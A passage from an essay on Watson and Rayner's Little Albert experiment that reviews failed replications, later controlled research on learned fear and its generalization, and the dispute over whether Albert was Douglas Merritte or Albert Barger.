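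The defence also creates a problem for Watson's larger theory, which traced children's everyday fears to slammed doors and claps of thunder. If a child can hear more than 50 loud noises and remain indifferent to a duck, everyday noises may often fail to make children fear whatever is nearby. English's result does little to discredit the Albert experiment, but it suggests that such learning needs stronger or more unusual frights than Watson's examples imply.

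### Unreliable conditioning or the wrong objects?

Many readers have nevertheless treated these studies as a fair test, and have explained the failures in two ways. The first is that Watson and Rayner's effect is unreliable, because they may have chosen an unusual infant or mistaken ordinary distress for conditioned fear. Bregman's results are the strongest evidence for this because she tested far more infants than the other experimenters. If half of all infants learned under her conditions, the chance that none of 15 would do so is about 1 in 33,000. If only one in ten learned, the chance is about 1 in 5. Her results are therefore strong evidence against a common effect under her conditions, but not against an occasional one.

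The other explanation is that the later experimenters chose the wrong objects. Brender took Bregman's failure to suggest that fear attaches "more readily" to some things than to others, an idea Seligman developed as preparedness. Watson and Rayner used a live animal, while English used a model of one and Bregman used wood and cloth. On this reading, infants learn to fear animals more readily than curtains, which would explain why conditioning worked with Albert and failed with Bregman's infants.

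These experiments cannot distinguish between the two, because the later experimenters changed both the object and the noise. Albert was shown a live rat and heard a clang that made him cry, while Bregman's infants were given blocks and heard a bell that they merely disliked. Either change could explain why the infants did not learn. Familiarity could also explain it, since they had probably handled wood and cloth every day without anything unpleasant happening. Long, harmless experience with an object can make it harder to learn that the object now signals something bad.

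The other results don't settle whether children learn to fear some kinds of object more easily than others. H. E. Jones's infant learned to respond to a light and sounds as signals for something unpleasant, which counts against the extreme view that only animals can become such signals. But the infant showed a skin response, not necessarily fear, and fear might depend more on the kind of object than the skin response does. Valentine's daughter already disliked the caterpillar, so her reaction cannot show that she would have learned to fear it more easily than the opera glasses.

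To separate these explanations, researchers could first find a noise that frightened each infant, then pair it with a rat for half of the infants and with an equally unfamiliar wooden object for the rest. If animals are easier to learn to fear, only the infants shown the rat should become afraid, or they should become afraid much sooner. Fear of both objects would suggest that the earlier failures came from weak noises, and fear of neither would suggest that Albert's reaction was unusual or that Watson and Rayner had misread it. Each group would also need a comparison group that heard the noise and saw the object at separate times, because a frightened infant might shrink from a rat more than from a piece of wood without having learned to fear either.

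## What later controlled studies show about learned fear

Watson claimed that people can learn to fear a harmless thing by encountering it together with something frightening, that the fear spreads to other things and lasts, and that many phobias begin this way. These claims could be true whatever happened to Albert, and later researchers tested them in much better controlled studies. Most participants were adults or schoolchildren, probably because few unpleasant stimuli are both effective and ethical to use with younger children. The evidence is therefore strongest for people much older than Albert.

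### The two-stimulus design

Watson and Rayner used what Jovanovic, Nylocks and Gamwell (2013), in *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development*, call a single-cue design, in which the experimenter pairs one stimulus with something unpleasant. Researchers who study people now often add a second stimulus that nothing unpleasant ever follows. They call the paired stimulus the danger signal, or CS+, and the unpaired one the safety signal, or CS−. A typical experiment has four steps:

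1. The experimenter chooses two harmless stimuli of the same kind, such as two faces. One face is the danger signal for half of the participants, and the other face is the danger signal for the rest.
2. He shows both faces several times with nothing unpleasant, to check that people react to them alike.
3. He then shows them in a mixed order. A shock or a scream follows the danger signal on most of its appearances and never follows the safety signal.
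4. He measures the reaction to each face and subtracts the reaction to the safety signal from the reaction to the danger signal.

Subtracting the reaction to the safety signal from the reaction to the danger signal removes the problem of sensitization. Suppose a person's reaction has three parts: his ordinary reaction to any face (*b*), the extra jumpiness from having had several shocks (*s*), and whatever he has learned about this particular face (*l*). He reacts to the danger signal with *b* + *s* + *l* and to the safety signal with *b* + *s*, so the difference is *l*. If the shocks have only made him jumpy, the difference is zero. Watson and Rayner saw only Albert's total reaction to the rat and had no good way to tell how much of it was jumpiness.

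Swapping the faces between participants controls for the possibility that one looks more sinister. Mixing the order prevents either face from regularly appearing just after a shock, when people are most tense.

The difference between the two responses can understate what a person has learned, though, because learned fear can spread to the safety signal as well. This matters most with young children. Jovanovic and colleagues describe an early study of children aged 2 to 11 in which those under 6 did not react differently to the two signals. In a later study of children aged 3 to 8, conditioned skin responses grew with age, with a large increase between 5 and 6. A clear difference is good evidence of learning, but the lack of one is hard to interpret, because the youngest children may have learned nothing or may have learned to fear one signal and extended that fear to the other.

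Watson and Rayner would have faced the same difficulty if they had shown Albert a second animal without the noise. If he had fled from both, they could have said that his fear of the first animal had transferred to the second, but a critic could have replied that he was just jumpy.

### How far a learned fear spreads

In *Generalization of conditioned fear-potentiated startle in humans*, Lissek, Biggs and colleagues (2008) measured a generalization gradient for fear by showing 20 healthy adults ten rings on a screen, ranging from 2.0 to 4.7 inches across in 0.3-inch steps. For half of the participants, the largest ring signaled danger and the smallest signaled safety, and for the others it was the reverse.

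During training, the danger ring appeared 12 times, and nine of those appearances ended with an electric shock to the wrist. Participants rated the shock as highly uncomfortable but not painful. After a ten-minute break, they saw all ten rings. The shock still followed the danger ring half the time, to prevent extinction, but never followed any other ring.

To measure fear, the researchers played a brief, loud burst of noise through headphones on half of the trials and recorded how hard the participant blinked. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are already afraid. On the other trials, participants rated their risk of a shock from 1 to 3. The researchers combined neighbouring rings into pairs, and the table gives the average blink strength for each pair in the final test.

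| On the screen | Strength of blink (microvolts) |
|---|---|
| Danger ring | 32.8 |
| The two rings closest to it in size | 26.7 |
| The next two | 21.9 |
| The next two | 18.6 |
| The two rings closest to the safe ring | 19.8 |
| Safe ring | 16.1 |
| No ring (between trials) | 16.6 |

The two rings closest in size to the danger ring clearly made people blink harder than the safe ring did. The effect of the next two fell just short of the researchers' strict statistical threshold, and the remaining four had no reliable effect. The effect on risk ratings extended further, to all but the two rings most like the safe one. Participants also took longer to rate the rings that resembled the danger ring than to rate the safe ring, which suggests they were unsure about them.

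Watson was therefore right that a learned fear can spread to things that never accompanied the fright. General jumpiness cannot explain the result, because it should have strengthened the blink for every ring, and people blinked no harder at the safe ring than when there was no ring. But the spread was limited in these adults, who blinked reliably harder only for rings within 0.6 inches of the danger ring.

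The same measurements show that simply comparing responses before and after training can be misleading. Before training, the average blink with the danger ring on the screen was 32.9 microvolts, almost exactly what it was in the final test. With only that ring, a researcher might have concluded that nobody had learned anything. But over the same period the blink for the safe ring fell from 29.7 to 16.1 microvolts, presumably because people got used to the noise. Learning had kept the reaction to the danger ring high while the reaction to everything else declined. Watson and Rayner relied mainly on comparing Albert before and after, so a rise in his general fearfulness could have led them to see learning where there was none.

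Dunsmoor and Paz (2015) use an experiment with pigeons to argue that generalization is more than a failure to tell things apart. The birds' responses declined smoothly as the colour of a light moved further from the trained colour, with no abrupt drop where pigeons see one colour give way to another. The birds went on responding to colours they could distinguish from the original. So people may not simply have mistaken a 4.4-inch ring for a 4.7-inch one, and a child might fear a rabbit even though he can see that it is not a rat.

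Children show a gradient too. Reinhard, Slyschak and colleagues (2021), in *Fear conditioning and stimulus generalization in association with age in children*, tested 133 healthy children and adolescents aged 8 to 17. The children saw the neutral faces of two actresses, one the danger face and the other the safe face. The danger face appeared 12 times in training, and ten of those times it was followed by a 95-decibel scream and the actress's expression changed to fear. The children later saw four blends of the two faces, in steps of 20%. They rated the two blends closest to the danger face as more unpleasant and more arousing than the safe face, and thought a scream was more likely to follow them. Their ratings of the other two blends did not differ reliably from those of the safe face.

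Older children learned sooner which face predicted a scream. Halfway through training, the gap between how much a child expected a scream after the danger face and after the safe face correlated with age at 0.38. The correlation was gone by the end of training because the younger children had caught up. Most of the age difference arose because older children recognized the safe face as safe more quickly. An earlier study by the same group found that children aged eight to ten generalize fear more widely than adults.

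This trend may not extend to infancy, since eight-year-olds are much older than an eleven-month-old. If it did, a baby's fear might spread very widely, much as Watson supposed. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, a study plan from 2026, describes the research on age as preliminary and the relationship as non-linear. In one study it cites, children aged eight to ten reacted strongly to both the danger signal and the safety signal, while adolescents' reactions declined steadily from the first to the second, as adults' do.

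Modern researchers have better instruments than Watson had, but they still have to infer fear from these measures. Lissek and colleagues preferred the blink to skin conductance, which is more sensitive to attention. Tyson, Dawoodjee and colleagues (2025), in *Fear Conditioning With Film Clip and Electric Shock Unconditioned Stimuli*, raise another doubt about skin conductance. People tend to rate violent film clips as more unpleasant than mild shocks, yet they sweat less at a signal for a clip than at a signal for a shock. Tyson and colleagues conclude that the skin's response to a shock signal may not purely reflect fear of the shock.

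### Spread by meaning

Rings and faces vary along a visible scale, but people also group things by what they are. In *Role of conceptual knowledge in learning and retention of conditioned fear*, Dunsmoor, Martin and LaBar (2011) tested whether learned fear can follow these categories. They showed people varied pictures of animals and tools, and gave each participant shocks with some of the pictures from one category and none from the other.

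The design is the same as with two faces, except that each signal is now a whole category. Different animals look so unlike each other that a person cannot do well by remembering the shape or colour of one picture, and has to notice that the shocks come with animals. According to *Words putting pain in motion*, a later study of pain and fear, people in such experiments come to fear other members of the category that were never paired with a shock. Vervoort and colleagues found a similar result with abstract figures.

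*The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization* (2024) recounts how researchers have since repeated the finding in several forms. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, a 2019 review, goes further and suggests that physical resemblance probably explains only a small part of how patients' fears spread. For example, someone who has been trapped in a lift may come to fear aeroplanes and crowds, which look nothing like a lift but can also make a person feel trapped.

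Watson's 1919 prediction named a category, "any moving furry animal", so in a sense he anticipated this work. But he thought fears transferred through conditioned reactions, without ideas or reasoning, and the spread of fear from lifts to aeroplanes is hard to explain without considering what the person knows. An adult conditioned to fear seals might shrink from a sealskin coat because he knows where sealskin comes from. Albert didn't know this, so if his fear spread to the coat, it must have spread through something he could see or feel. The experiments on categories support Watson's claim that fears spread widely, but they are a poor guide to what happened in an infant.

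### Learning fear from other people

Most controlled studies of fear learning in very young children use a parent's face instead of a loud noise. In *Mother knows best*, Gerull and Rapee (2002) showed 30 toddlers a rubber snake and a rubber spider. Each child's mother reacted to one toy with pleasure and to the other with fear or disgust. The toys reappeared after one and ten minutes, while the mother kept a neutral face. The toddlers showed more fear of the toy their mother had reacted to negatively and avoided it more. Girls avoided it more than boys did.

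Dubi, Rapee and colleagues (2007), in *Maternal Modeling and the Acquisition of Fear and Avoidance in Toddlers*, repeated the experiment in Sydney with 71 toddlers aged 15 to 20 months. They added a rubber flower and a rubber mushroom to test whether children learn more readily about snakes and spiders. Each mother uncovered a toy and reacted to it for 30 seconds with her face, voice and gestures. She could say how ugly or nice the toy was, but not name it or tell the child what to do. Two raters later scored the toddlers' reactions on video from −2 (obvious fear, or retreat) to +2 (broad smiles, or approaching and exploring the toy).

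| When the toddler saw the toy | Emotion, mother positive | Emotion, mother negative | Approach, mother positive | Approach, mother negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the mother reacted | 0.75 | −0.04 | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| One minute later, mother neutral | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| Ten minutes later, mother neutral | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The mother's reaction clearly affected the toddlers at first. The researchers tested them again when she was neutral, because part of the effect could have been imitation of her mood. After a minute the effect was smaller but still present, so the toddlers had learned something about the toy itself. After ten minutes the effect had disappeared.

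The effect was also mild. With a neutral mother, toddlers had averaged 0.52 for emotion and 1.1 for approach when they saw other toys of the same kinds. While their mothers were showing disgust, they still approached more than they retreated, on average. These children became less keen on a toy, which is some way from the terror that many people imagine in Albert. (Dubi and colleagues did exclude two toddlers who became distressed during testing.)

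Dubi and colleagues suspected that the effect faded because several toddlers had touched the toys and found them harmless. But they also mention a study by Egliston and Rapee in which the learned fear faded quickly even though the experimenters took the toys away before the children could touch them. Older children may keep such fears longer. When Askew and Field showed children pictures of unfamiliar animals together with scared faces, the children still reported more fear of those animals a week later, and an indirect test found a difference up to three months later.

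Two trained raters who could replay video of the toddlers agreed only moderately about the children's emotions, including how frightened they were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.56 for emotions and 0.77 for approach and avoidance. Watson and Rayner did not measure agreement between observers when they made their notes on Albert.

Infants of about Albert's age learn in this way too. *Exposure to Parents' Negative Emotions as a Developmental Pathway* reviews observations of many infants near the end of their first year with their parents and a new object. When a parent shows a negative emotion towards the object, the infant plays with it less, avoids it more and shows more distress. This makes it more plausible that Albert learned some of his wariness from the adults around him. Mary Cover Jones had already seen such learning in the toddler Vincent.

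Adults can also use observational learning to protect a child. Askew notes that a mother who first reacts happily to an object can prevent her child from later learning to fear it this way, much as Jones used unafraid children to reassure frightened ones.

### How long it lasts

Watson and Rayner claimed that conditioned emotional reactions persist throughout life, and animal research gives this claim some support. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* reports that a rat can learn a fear from a single pairing and keep it for its entire adult life. But the toddlers in Sydney lost their wariness within ten minutes. How long a learned fear lasts depends a lot on how strong the fright was and on what happens next.

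A fear can also survive treatment that seems to have removed it. Jovanovic and colleagues explain that during extinction, adults usually learn that the signal is now safe but keep most of the old memory. The fear may therefore return in a different setting, after another fright, or with time. The relapses Jones saw in Bobby and Peter fit this explanation well.

People also generalize safety less readily than fear. Vervoort and colleagues recount that people easily extend a learned fear to things that look similar, but that extinguishing the fear of one thing does little to reduce fear of the others. Lissek and colleagues suggest this is because wrongly treating a dangerous thing as safe can harm an animal far more than wrongly avoiding a safe one.

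### Are some fears easier to learn?

Many people fear snakes and spiders, but hardly anyone fears flowers. Common phobias should be more random if a child can learn to fear any harmless thing that is nearby during a fright, as Watson's theory implies. Martin Seligman argued in 1971 that evolution has prepared people to learn certain fears, because ancestors who quickly learned to fear common threats were more likely to survive. He predicted that people would learn these fears quickly and lose them slowly.

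Seligman used the contrast between Albert and Bregman's infants as evidence, but it is weak evidence because Bregman's bell did not frighten any of the infants. He also got some facts about Albert wrong.

From the 1970s onwards, the Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues tested the idea directly by comparing people's reactions to pictures of snakes and spiders with their reactions to pictures of flowers and mushrooms. Such a test needs two pictures of each kind, one that signals a shock and one that signals safety, because a person made nervous by shocks might react more to any snake, even one that had never signalled a shock. The experimenter can then check whether reactions to the two snake pictures differ more than reactions to the two flower pictures.

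Dubi and colleagues summarize this research, relying partly on a 1987 review by McNally. The laboratory evidence supported Seligman's prediction about extinction fairly well, because learned reactions to snakes and spiders lasted longer. It was much less consistent about whether people learned those reactions faster. Slow extinction could also occur because adults, who have heard all their lives that snakes are dangerous, need more convincing that one is safe.

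Monkeys reared in a laboratory have heard nothing of the sort, so the experiments by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook are the strongest evidence for preparedness. Dunne recounts that their monkeys did not fear snakes at first but quickly learned to after watching other monkeys that did. Dubi and colleagues add that monkeys that watched a frightened monkey with a toy snake or toy crocodile learned to fear the toy, while those that watched one with a flower or toy rabbit did not.

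The monkeys did not learn to fear the toy rabbit, which makes it harder to use Albert as an example of preparedness. He reacted more strongly to a rabbit than to anything else on the day of the main transfer tests. Monkeys may differ from people here, and a toy differs from a live rabbit. But if rabbits are not prepared objects, Albert's distress at one cannot be evidence for the theory.

The results from young children conflict. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed six-month-old infants pictures of spiders and flowers, or of snakes and fish. The infants' pupils widened more at the spiders and snakes. The researchers took this sign of arousal as support for evolved preparedness. Six-month-olds have had little chance to learn that spiders are dangerous, so experience is an unlikely explanation. But pupils can widen from interest as well as fear, and the study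 measured the infants' first reaction rather than their ability to learn.

Dubi and colleagues tested whether toddlers learned to fear a toy snake or spider more readily than a toy flower or mushroom, and found that they did not. The toddlers reacted to all four toys alike at the start. Their mothers' expressions then affected them about equally for both kinds of toy, and if anything they avoided the flower and the mushroom slightly more. The fear of snakes and spiders did not last longer either. A single demonstration may have been too few, since the monkeys had watched up to 12. Even so, a child strongly prepared to fear snakes ought to show some sign of it when his mother recoils from one.

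Preparedness remains a reasonable explanation of why some fears are so common and persistent. There is much less evidence that it explains why infants learn some fears and not others, which is how Seligman applied it to the Albert and Bregman studies.

### Does conditioning explain phobias?

Psychologists have mostly studied how often patients' phobias begin with conditioning by asking people how their fears started. In 1977 Stanley Rachman proposed three routes to a fear: direct conditioning, watching someone else's fear, and being told that something is dangerous. Reviews cited by Dubi and colleagues found evidence for all three. Direct conditioning more often led to clinical phobias, while observation and information more often contributed to milder fears.

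This gives Watson and Rayner partial support, since many patients trace their phobia to a frightening event. But Dubi and colleagues point out that the evidence comes mostly from adults' memories of childhood, and that the beginnings of a fear are probably too complex and subtle for people to report accurately. Someone who is terrified of dogs has a reason to search their memory for a bite. Researchers would also need to know how many people without the phobia were bitten. If 60 of 100 people in each group remember a bite, bites explain very little about why some people develop the phobia.

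Words may play a larger part in learned fear than Watson allowed. Field and colleagues gave children aged seven to nine information about two toy monsters, either in a story or in a video of a woman acting afraid. The story significantly increased the children's fear of a monster, but the video did not. An infant of Albert's age cannot follow a story, so experiments on infants cannot test this way of learning fear, which probably becomes important within a few years.

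Fear may also work differently in the wild than in the laboratory. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* describes an experiment in which hungry rats left a nest to look for food in a large arena. Sixteen of the rats heard a tone and then received a shock to the neck or back as they neared the food. Another 16 heard no tone, but a lifelike model owl lunged at them just before the same shock. The next day the researchers played the tone as each rat approached the food. Most of the rats that had been shocked after the tone ignored the tone and took the food. Most of those that had faced the owl and the shock fled to the nest, although they had never heard the tone before.

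The rats that fled had become wary of anything sudden in that place, which is sensitization, the process critics also suspect in Albert. They cannot have learned a connection between the tone and the attack. The experiment suggests that a single terrifying event may leave an animal broadly fearful without teaching it to fear the particular thing that came first. Watson assumed the opposite in his stories of children who learn to fear the dark from one clap of thunder. Each rat had only one training trial, so the experiment does not show that conditioning fails in natural surroundings.

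Differences between people are another gap in his account. Watson and Rayner thought that a less placid child than Albert would have kept his fears in full. Dubi and colleagues expected something similar of shy toddlers, but found only a weak link between temperament and emotional reactions, and none between temperament and avoidance. Their sample was bolder than average, which may have hidden a difference. In adults, the clearest difference is in how people respond to safe signals. Lissek and colleagues describe earlier work in which patients with anxiety disorders reacted more strongly than healthy people to signals that no shock ever followed. Such patients are slower to treat things that resemble a danger as safe, though they may not be unusually quick to learn what is dangerous.

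Comparing patients with healthy people cannot show whether this wide generalization leads to an anxiety disorder or results from one. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* sets out a longitudinal study that follows adolescents and adults to see whether how they generalize a learned fear predicts later anxiety problems. If people who later become ill already generalized more widely while they were well, Watson's idea of transfer would help explain who develops a disorder. Otherwise, wide generalization would look more like a symptom.

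## Who Albert was and what became of him

Watson and Rayner predicted that Albert's fears would last, but nobody followed up to find out. He left the hospital on the day of the last test, and psychologists lost track of him for almost ninety years. Beck and colleagues later proposed that he was Douglas Merritte, who died at six. Powell and colleagues instead proposed Albert Barger, who lived until 2007. Barger matches the published description much better, although some details fit neither boy.

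### The search that led to Douglas Merritte

Beck and colleagues worked out when Albert was born from their estimate of when the experiment began. In the autumn of 1919, Watson asked the president of Johns Hopkins for $450 to buy 1,000 feet of film, and the university approved the money on 19 November. On 5 December Watson wrote to thank him, adding that he was only "waiting for a warm spell" to begin. Beck and colleagues placed the first session within a week of this letter. Albert was 8 months 26 days old at that session, so they concluded that he was born between 2 and 16 March 1919.

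Next they looked for his mother, whom Watson and Rayner had described as a wet nurse at the Harriet Lane Home. On 2 January 1920 a census taker had listed 379 people living at the hospital, none under 14 and none described as a wet nurse. But three women were listed as "foster mothers", which could have meant the same thing. One of them, Ethel Carter, was Black, whereas the baby in Watson's film appears to be white. Another, Pearl Barger, had a surname beginning with B, but they found no sign that she had a child in several hundred hours of searching. The third, Arvilla Merritte, had given birth to a boy at Johns Hopkins on 9 March 1919.

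The birth record included Arvilla's maiden name, Irons. One of Beck's students entered it in a genealogical database and found her grandsons. Gary Irons, one of the grandsons, confirmed that she had worked at the Harriet Lane Home and had named the baby Douglas. On 5 December, the date of Watson's letter, Douglas was 8 months 26 days old.

To judge whether this could be a coincidence, Beck and colleagues assumed that half of the wet nurses' babies were boys, that half were white, and that births were spread evenly over the year. On these assumptions, one baby in 104 would be a white boy born in the right two weeks (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/26). They thought the hospital housed no more than four wet nurses at a time, so the chance that any of the other three had a matching son was about 3%. A second candidate was therefore unlikely but still possible, and they did not yet know whether Pearl Barger had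 a baby.

They also compared a studio portrait of Douglas with stills from the film. William Rodriguez of the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology thought the pictures "could be the same individual", but many pairs of unrelated babies might look that similar. He warned that babies' faces change too quickly for a firm identification.

The name was the main difficulty. Beck and colleagues suggested that Watson invented "Albert B." as a playful reference to John Albert Broadus, the Baptist minister from whom he got his middle name.

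### A March session in a February journal

Beck and colleagues estimated that the last session took place in late March or early April 1920, although the journal issue that reports it is dated February. Besides the library stamps, they had other evidence that the issue came out late. The journal had stopped publishing during the First World War, and Watson, its editor, had to find articles and subscribers again. He could also have added his own article at the last minute without sending it to reviewers. In December 1922 he wrote that the issues "now come out on time", which implies that earlier ones had not.

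The purchase of the film is even better evidence that the issue came out late. If the last session had taken place by the end of January, Watson would have had to film the first session in late September or early October, when he was still asking for money to buy film. Nobody has found the month of publication, but a late issue explains the dates well.

### The claim that Albert had brain damage

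Beck and colleagues at first believed that Douglas was healthy during the experiment. According to his death certificate, he developed hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, in 1922. But the psychologist Alan Fridlund was struck by how passive Albert looked in the film and suspected that the illness had begun earlier. Douglas's nephew, Gary Irons, then obtained the hospital file, which proved that Douglas had been ill before 1922.

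Fridlund and colleagues reported in 2012 that Douglas entered the hospital with hydrocephalus when he was six weeks old. Over the next ten weeks doctors put needles into his brain and lower spine nine times, which gave him meningitis. An X-ray on 6 December showed "very marked hydrocephalus", and two weeks later an eye specialist found that his optic nerves had wasted.

Fridlund and colleagues argued that similar damage was visible in the film. They noted that Albert never smiles in it, follows moving animals weakly and hardly looks at the adults. Fridlund also showed the film to William Goldie, a pediatric neurologist, without saying who the baby was. Goldie noticed that Albert scooped at a block instead of gripping it between thumb and finger. He suspected autism, intellectual disability or a disease of the brain's white matter. Another clinician, Jill Waterman, thought the baby might have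 suffered severe neglect or might have a neurological or developmental problem.

Goldie did not know he was watching Little Albert, but Fridlund had told him that the baby's "cognitive and neurological status was uncertain", so he was not a neutral judge. Diagnosis from film is also unreliable. Powell and colleagues describe a study by Werner and others in which a paediatrician watched films of babies aged eight to ten months. The paediatrician recognized 14 of the 15 who were later diagnosed with autism, but also judged that 8 of 15 normal babies had it.

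Powell and colleagues also interpreted the film differently, noting that Albert picks up a small marble neatly between thumb and finger, turns his palm upwards to examine a dog's paw, and crawls on his hands and feet. He is placid, but Watson had reported that other wet nurses' babies were just as unmoved by animals. A silent film of a baby looking at objects is also poor evidence of how well he babbled or how sociable he was.

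Fridlund and colleagues offered two other arguments that Albert was Douglas. In one, they compared Albert's head with toy blocks in the film and estimated its circumference at 46.1 cm, close to the 46.5 cm that doctors had measured for Douglas 12 days earlier. But Douglas's head was growing abnormally fast and reached 48 cm nine days after the filming, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

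The other argument was about dates. Fridlund and colleagues counted 576 days from Douglas's birth to Watson's dismissal, excluded about 407 on which nobody could have tested him, and found that all of Albert's visits fell on the remaining 169. But on many of the excluded days no baby could have been tested, because Watson or Rayner was away or the university had not yet paid for film. Douglas himself was too ill, or was having surgery or extensive tests, on only about 69 of them. Their dates also put the last session on 30 March, six days after Douglas's mother had taken him home against medical advice. Fridlund and colleagues suggested that he might have stayed on in her room at the hospital, but had no record of it.

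### The search that led to Albert Barger

Powell and colleagues, who included the professional genealogist Christopher Smithson, looked again at Pearl Barger. According to a family history posted online, a Pearl Barger had married a Charles Martinek in 1921, and one of their three children was called Albert. Charles preferred the surname Martin. The Baltimore birth index listed a baby born to Pearl and Charles Martin in 1919, and the 1940 census listed their eldest child as William A., aged 21.

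This child was William Albert Martin. His mother, Pearl, worked as a wet nurse at the Harriet Lane Home from 14 May 1919 to 31 March 1920, and the staff recorded him as Albert Barger. His hospital file survived at Johns Hopkins, and his niece, Dorothy Parthree, supported Powell's request to read it.

If the baby was Albert Barger, Watson did not need a pseudonym, because "Albert B." would have been an ordinary way to refer to him in print. Powell and colleagues checked the 1920 volume of Watson's journal and found 13 articles that discussed individual participants. Five gave full names, five used what looked like initials or parts of names, and only three made the participants clearly anonymous.

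The table compares the two boys with Albert, using Watson and Rayner's article, the film and his estimated birth date.

| | Albert | Douglas Merritte | Albert Barger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Albert B." | Douglas Merritte | William Albert Barger, known as Albert |
| Birth date | Estimated at 2 to 16 March 1919 | 9 March 1919 | 10 March 1919 in the hospital file; 9 March on the birth certificate |
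| Age on leaving hospital | 12 months 21 days | 12 months 15 days | 12 months 21 days |
| Weight near 9 months | 21 lb | 14 lb 15 oz | 21 lb 15 oz |
| Health | "Healthy from birth" | Hydrocephalus from early infancy; meningitis | Generally good; common childhood illnesses |
| Sight | No problem mentioned; picks up a marble in the film | Damaged optic nerves; "does not appear to see" a week before the first session | No problem mentioned |
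| Movement | Crawled on hands and feet before 9 months | Never walked, according to his family | Stood with support in his crib at 9 months 10 days |

Weight is the strongest evidence against Merritte. He was about six pounds lighter than the reported figure, and below the 16 pounds that doctors then considered the minimum for a healthy baby of his age. Watson could have misreported a weight, but he could not have made a thin baby look fat on film, and Fridlund and colleagues themselves called the filmed Albert "obese". Barger was only about a pound too heavy, which rounding or an earlier weighing might explain. (In a later book Watson gave 21 pounds as Albert's weight at 11 months, which fits neither boy. Barger then weighed 24 pounds 8 ounces and Merritte 16 pounds 8 ounces.)

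Barger also left the hospital at exactly the same age as Albert, on 31 March 1920, going by the birth date of 10 March in the hospital's records. The date on his birth certificate would make him one day too old, but Watson and Rayner probably took his age from the hospital's records.

Fridlund and colleagues had tried to rule out any child born after 9 March. Watson and Rayner reported that Albert aged one month and one day in the 30 days between the last two sessions, though they once gave the interval as 31 days. Fridlund and colleagues reasoned that this was possible only if the earlier session fell in February 1920, a leap year. Powell and colleagues showed that the earlier session could also have fallen on 1 March. A boy born on 10 March 1919 was 11 months 20 days old that day and 12 months 21 days old on 31 March, 30 days later. His first session would have been on 6 December, the day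 after Watson wrote in a letter that he had not yet begun. Merritte's would have been on the day of the letter.

### Where Barger does not fit

Watson later wrote that he could not test Albert again because an out-of-town family had adopted him shortly after he left. Neither boy is known to have been adopted, and both apparently grew up with their mothers. Powell and colleagues suggest that relatives or friends might have looked after Barger until his parents married in 1921, but they have no record of this. *Watson's alleged Little Albert scandal* (Digdon, Powell and Smithson, 2014) adds that Watson may simply have been mistaken.

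Barger was not quite "healthy from birth" either. He had diarrhoea in October, measles and an ear infection in late January, a persistent cough in February and a cold in mid-March. Watson and Rayner may have thought these illnesses too ordinary to mention, but they could hardly have thought the same of hydrocephalus.

The hospital's notes on the two departures slightly favour Merritte as Albert. Watson and Rayner wrote that they knew about a month ahead that Albert would leave. Staff had planned to discharge Merritte on 31 March, but his mother took him away early. They wrote of Barger, "Mother suddenly decided to leave the hospital." Barger's mother, Pearl, might have told Watson of her plans without telling the ward, but there is no known record of that.

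Photographs don't help much in deciding whether Barger was Albert, because his niece had none of him as a child. As an adult he seems to have had attached earlobes, like the baby in the film, but an estimated 20% to 35% of white people have them.

Digdon and colleagues objected that Fridlund and colleagues had turned a hypothesis into a fact. In 2009 the evidence had strongly supported the idea that Merritte was Albert, but in 2012 they wrote that Albert "was" Merritte. Once they had accepted this, they could treat Merritte's illness only as evidence that Watson's description of Albert was false, when it might instead have been evidence that they had the wrong baby.

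The journal *History of Psychology* published a further exchange in 2020. Digdon (2020), in *The Little Albert controversy*, used the search as an example of how confirmation bias and overconfidence can mislead historians and get past peer reviewers. Harris also argued for Barger. Fridlund, Beck and colleagues (2020), in *The case for Douglas Merritte*, replied that their critics' claims were "incautious and expedient" and that Merritte was still the closest fit to Watson's "extremely phlegmatic" Albert. They complained that Harris had accused them of withholding evidence and of charging Watson unjustly.

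A year later Powell and Schmaltz judged that everything in the film was within the normal range for an infant, which contradicts the diagnosis of brain damage, though Powell was not neutral. Mead Jasperse and Kelly (2023) mentioned the claim of impairment in *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* but did not try to settle it.

Albert was probably Barger. Albert's placid temperament is weak evidence that he was Merritte, given the differences in name, weight and leaving date. He could have been a third child whose mother the census taker missed, but that child would have to match the description at least as well as Barger does.

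### What each identity would change about the result

If Albert was Merritte, the experiment is nearly worthless as evidence about normal children. A baby who could barely see might have sat calmly in front of a rat, a dog or a burning newspaper because he barely noticed them, so the baseline would not show that he was unafraid of them. His later distress might have come from being touched by things he had not seen coming, and the comparisons between white and dark objects would mean very little.

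Fridlund and colleagues cited the last session to support this reading, because Albert pulled away from the rat only when it touched him. They thought Merritte probably had blurred or double vision, or trouble recognizing what he saw, because his pupils still reacted to light at 17 months. But poor sight is hard to reconcile with the earlier sessions, in which Albert whimpered or cried as soon as the rat appeared. If Albert was Merritte, either the notes are wrong about this or he saw much better than his doctors thought.

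If Albert was Barger, Watson and Rayner did test a sturdy, generally healthy infant, as they claimed. This removes only one of the objections to the experiment. Illness would still be a minor problem, because Barger's birth date puts the first two pairings on 13 February 1920, and doctors recorded his persistent cough on 6 and 14 February. He may therefore have been more irritable than usual when the training began.

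Either identity helps explain the two-month gap between the baseline and the first pairing. Both boys had measles in late January, and Merritte's ward had a case of diphtheria on 29 January. Watson may have had good reason to keep any baby from the nursery out of his laboratory for a while.

### Barger's dislike of dogs

Because Barger lived a long life, his case is a possible test of Watson and Rayner's claim that conditioned fears persist. Powell and colleagues expected to find no lasting fear and were "greatly surprised" when Dorothy Parthree told them that her uncle had disliked dogs and animals in general. When he visited, the family kept their dogs in another room. He hated barking and sometimes covered his ears when he heard it.

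Barger told his niece that he had disliked dogs since childhood, when he saw his own dog die in an accident and was distressed by it. Parthree described the feeling as a dislike more than a phobia, and Barger's wife used to tease him about it. He was also fastidious about his clothes and appearance, and may have found animals messy. His dislike therefore need not have come from the dog that barked in Albert's face in the lecture room.

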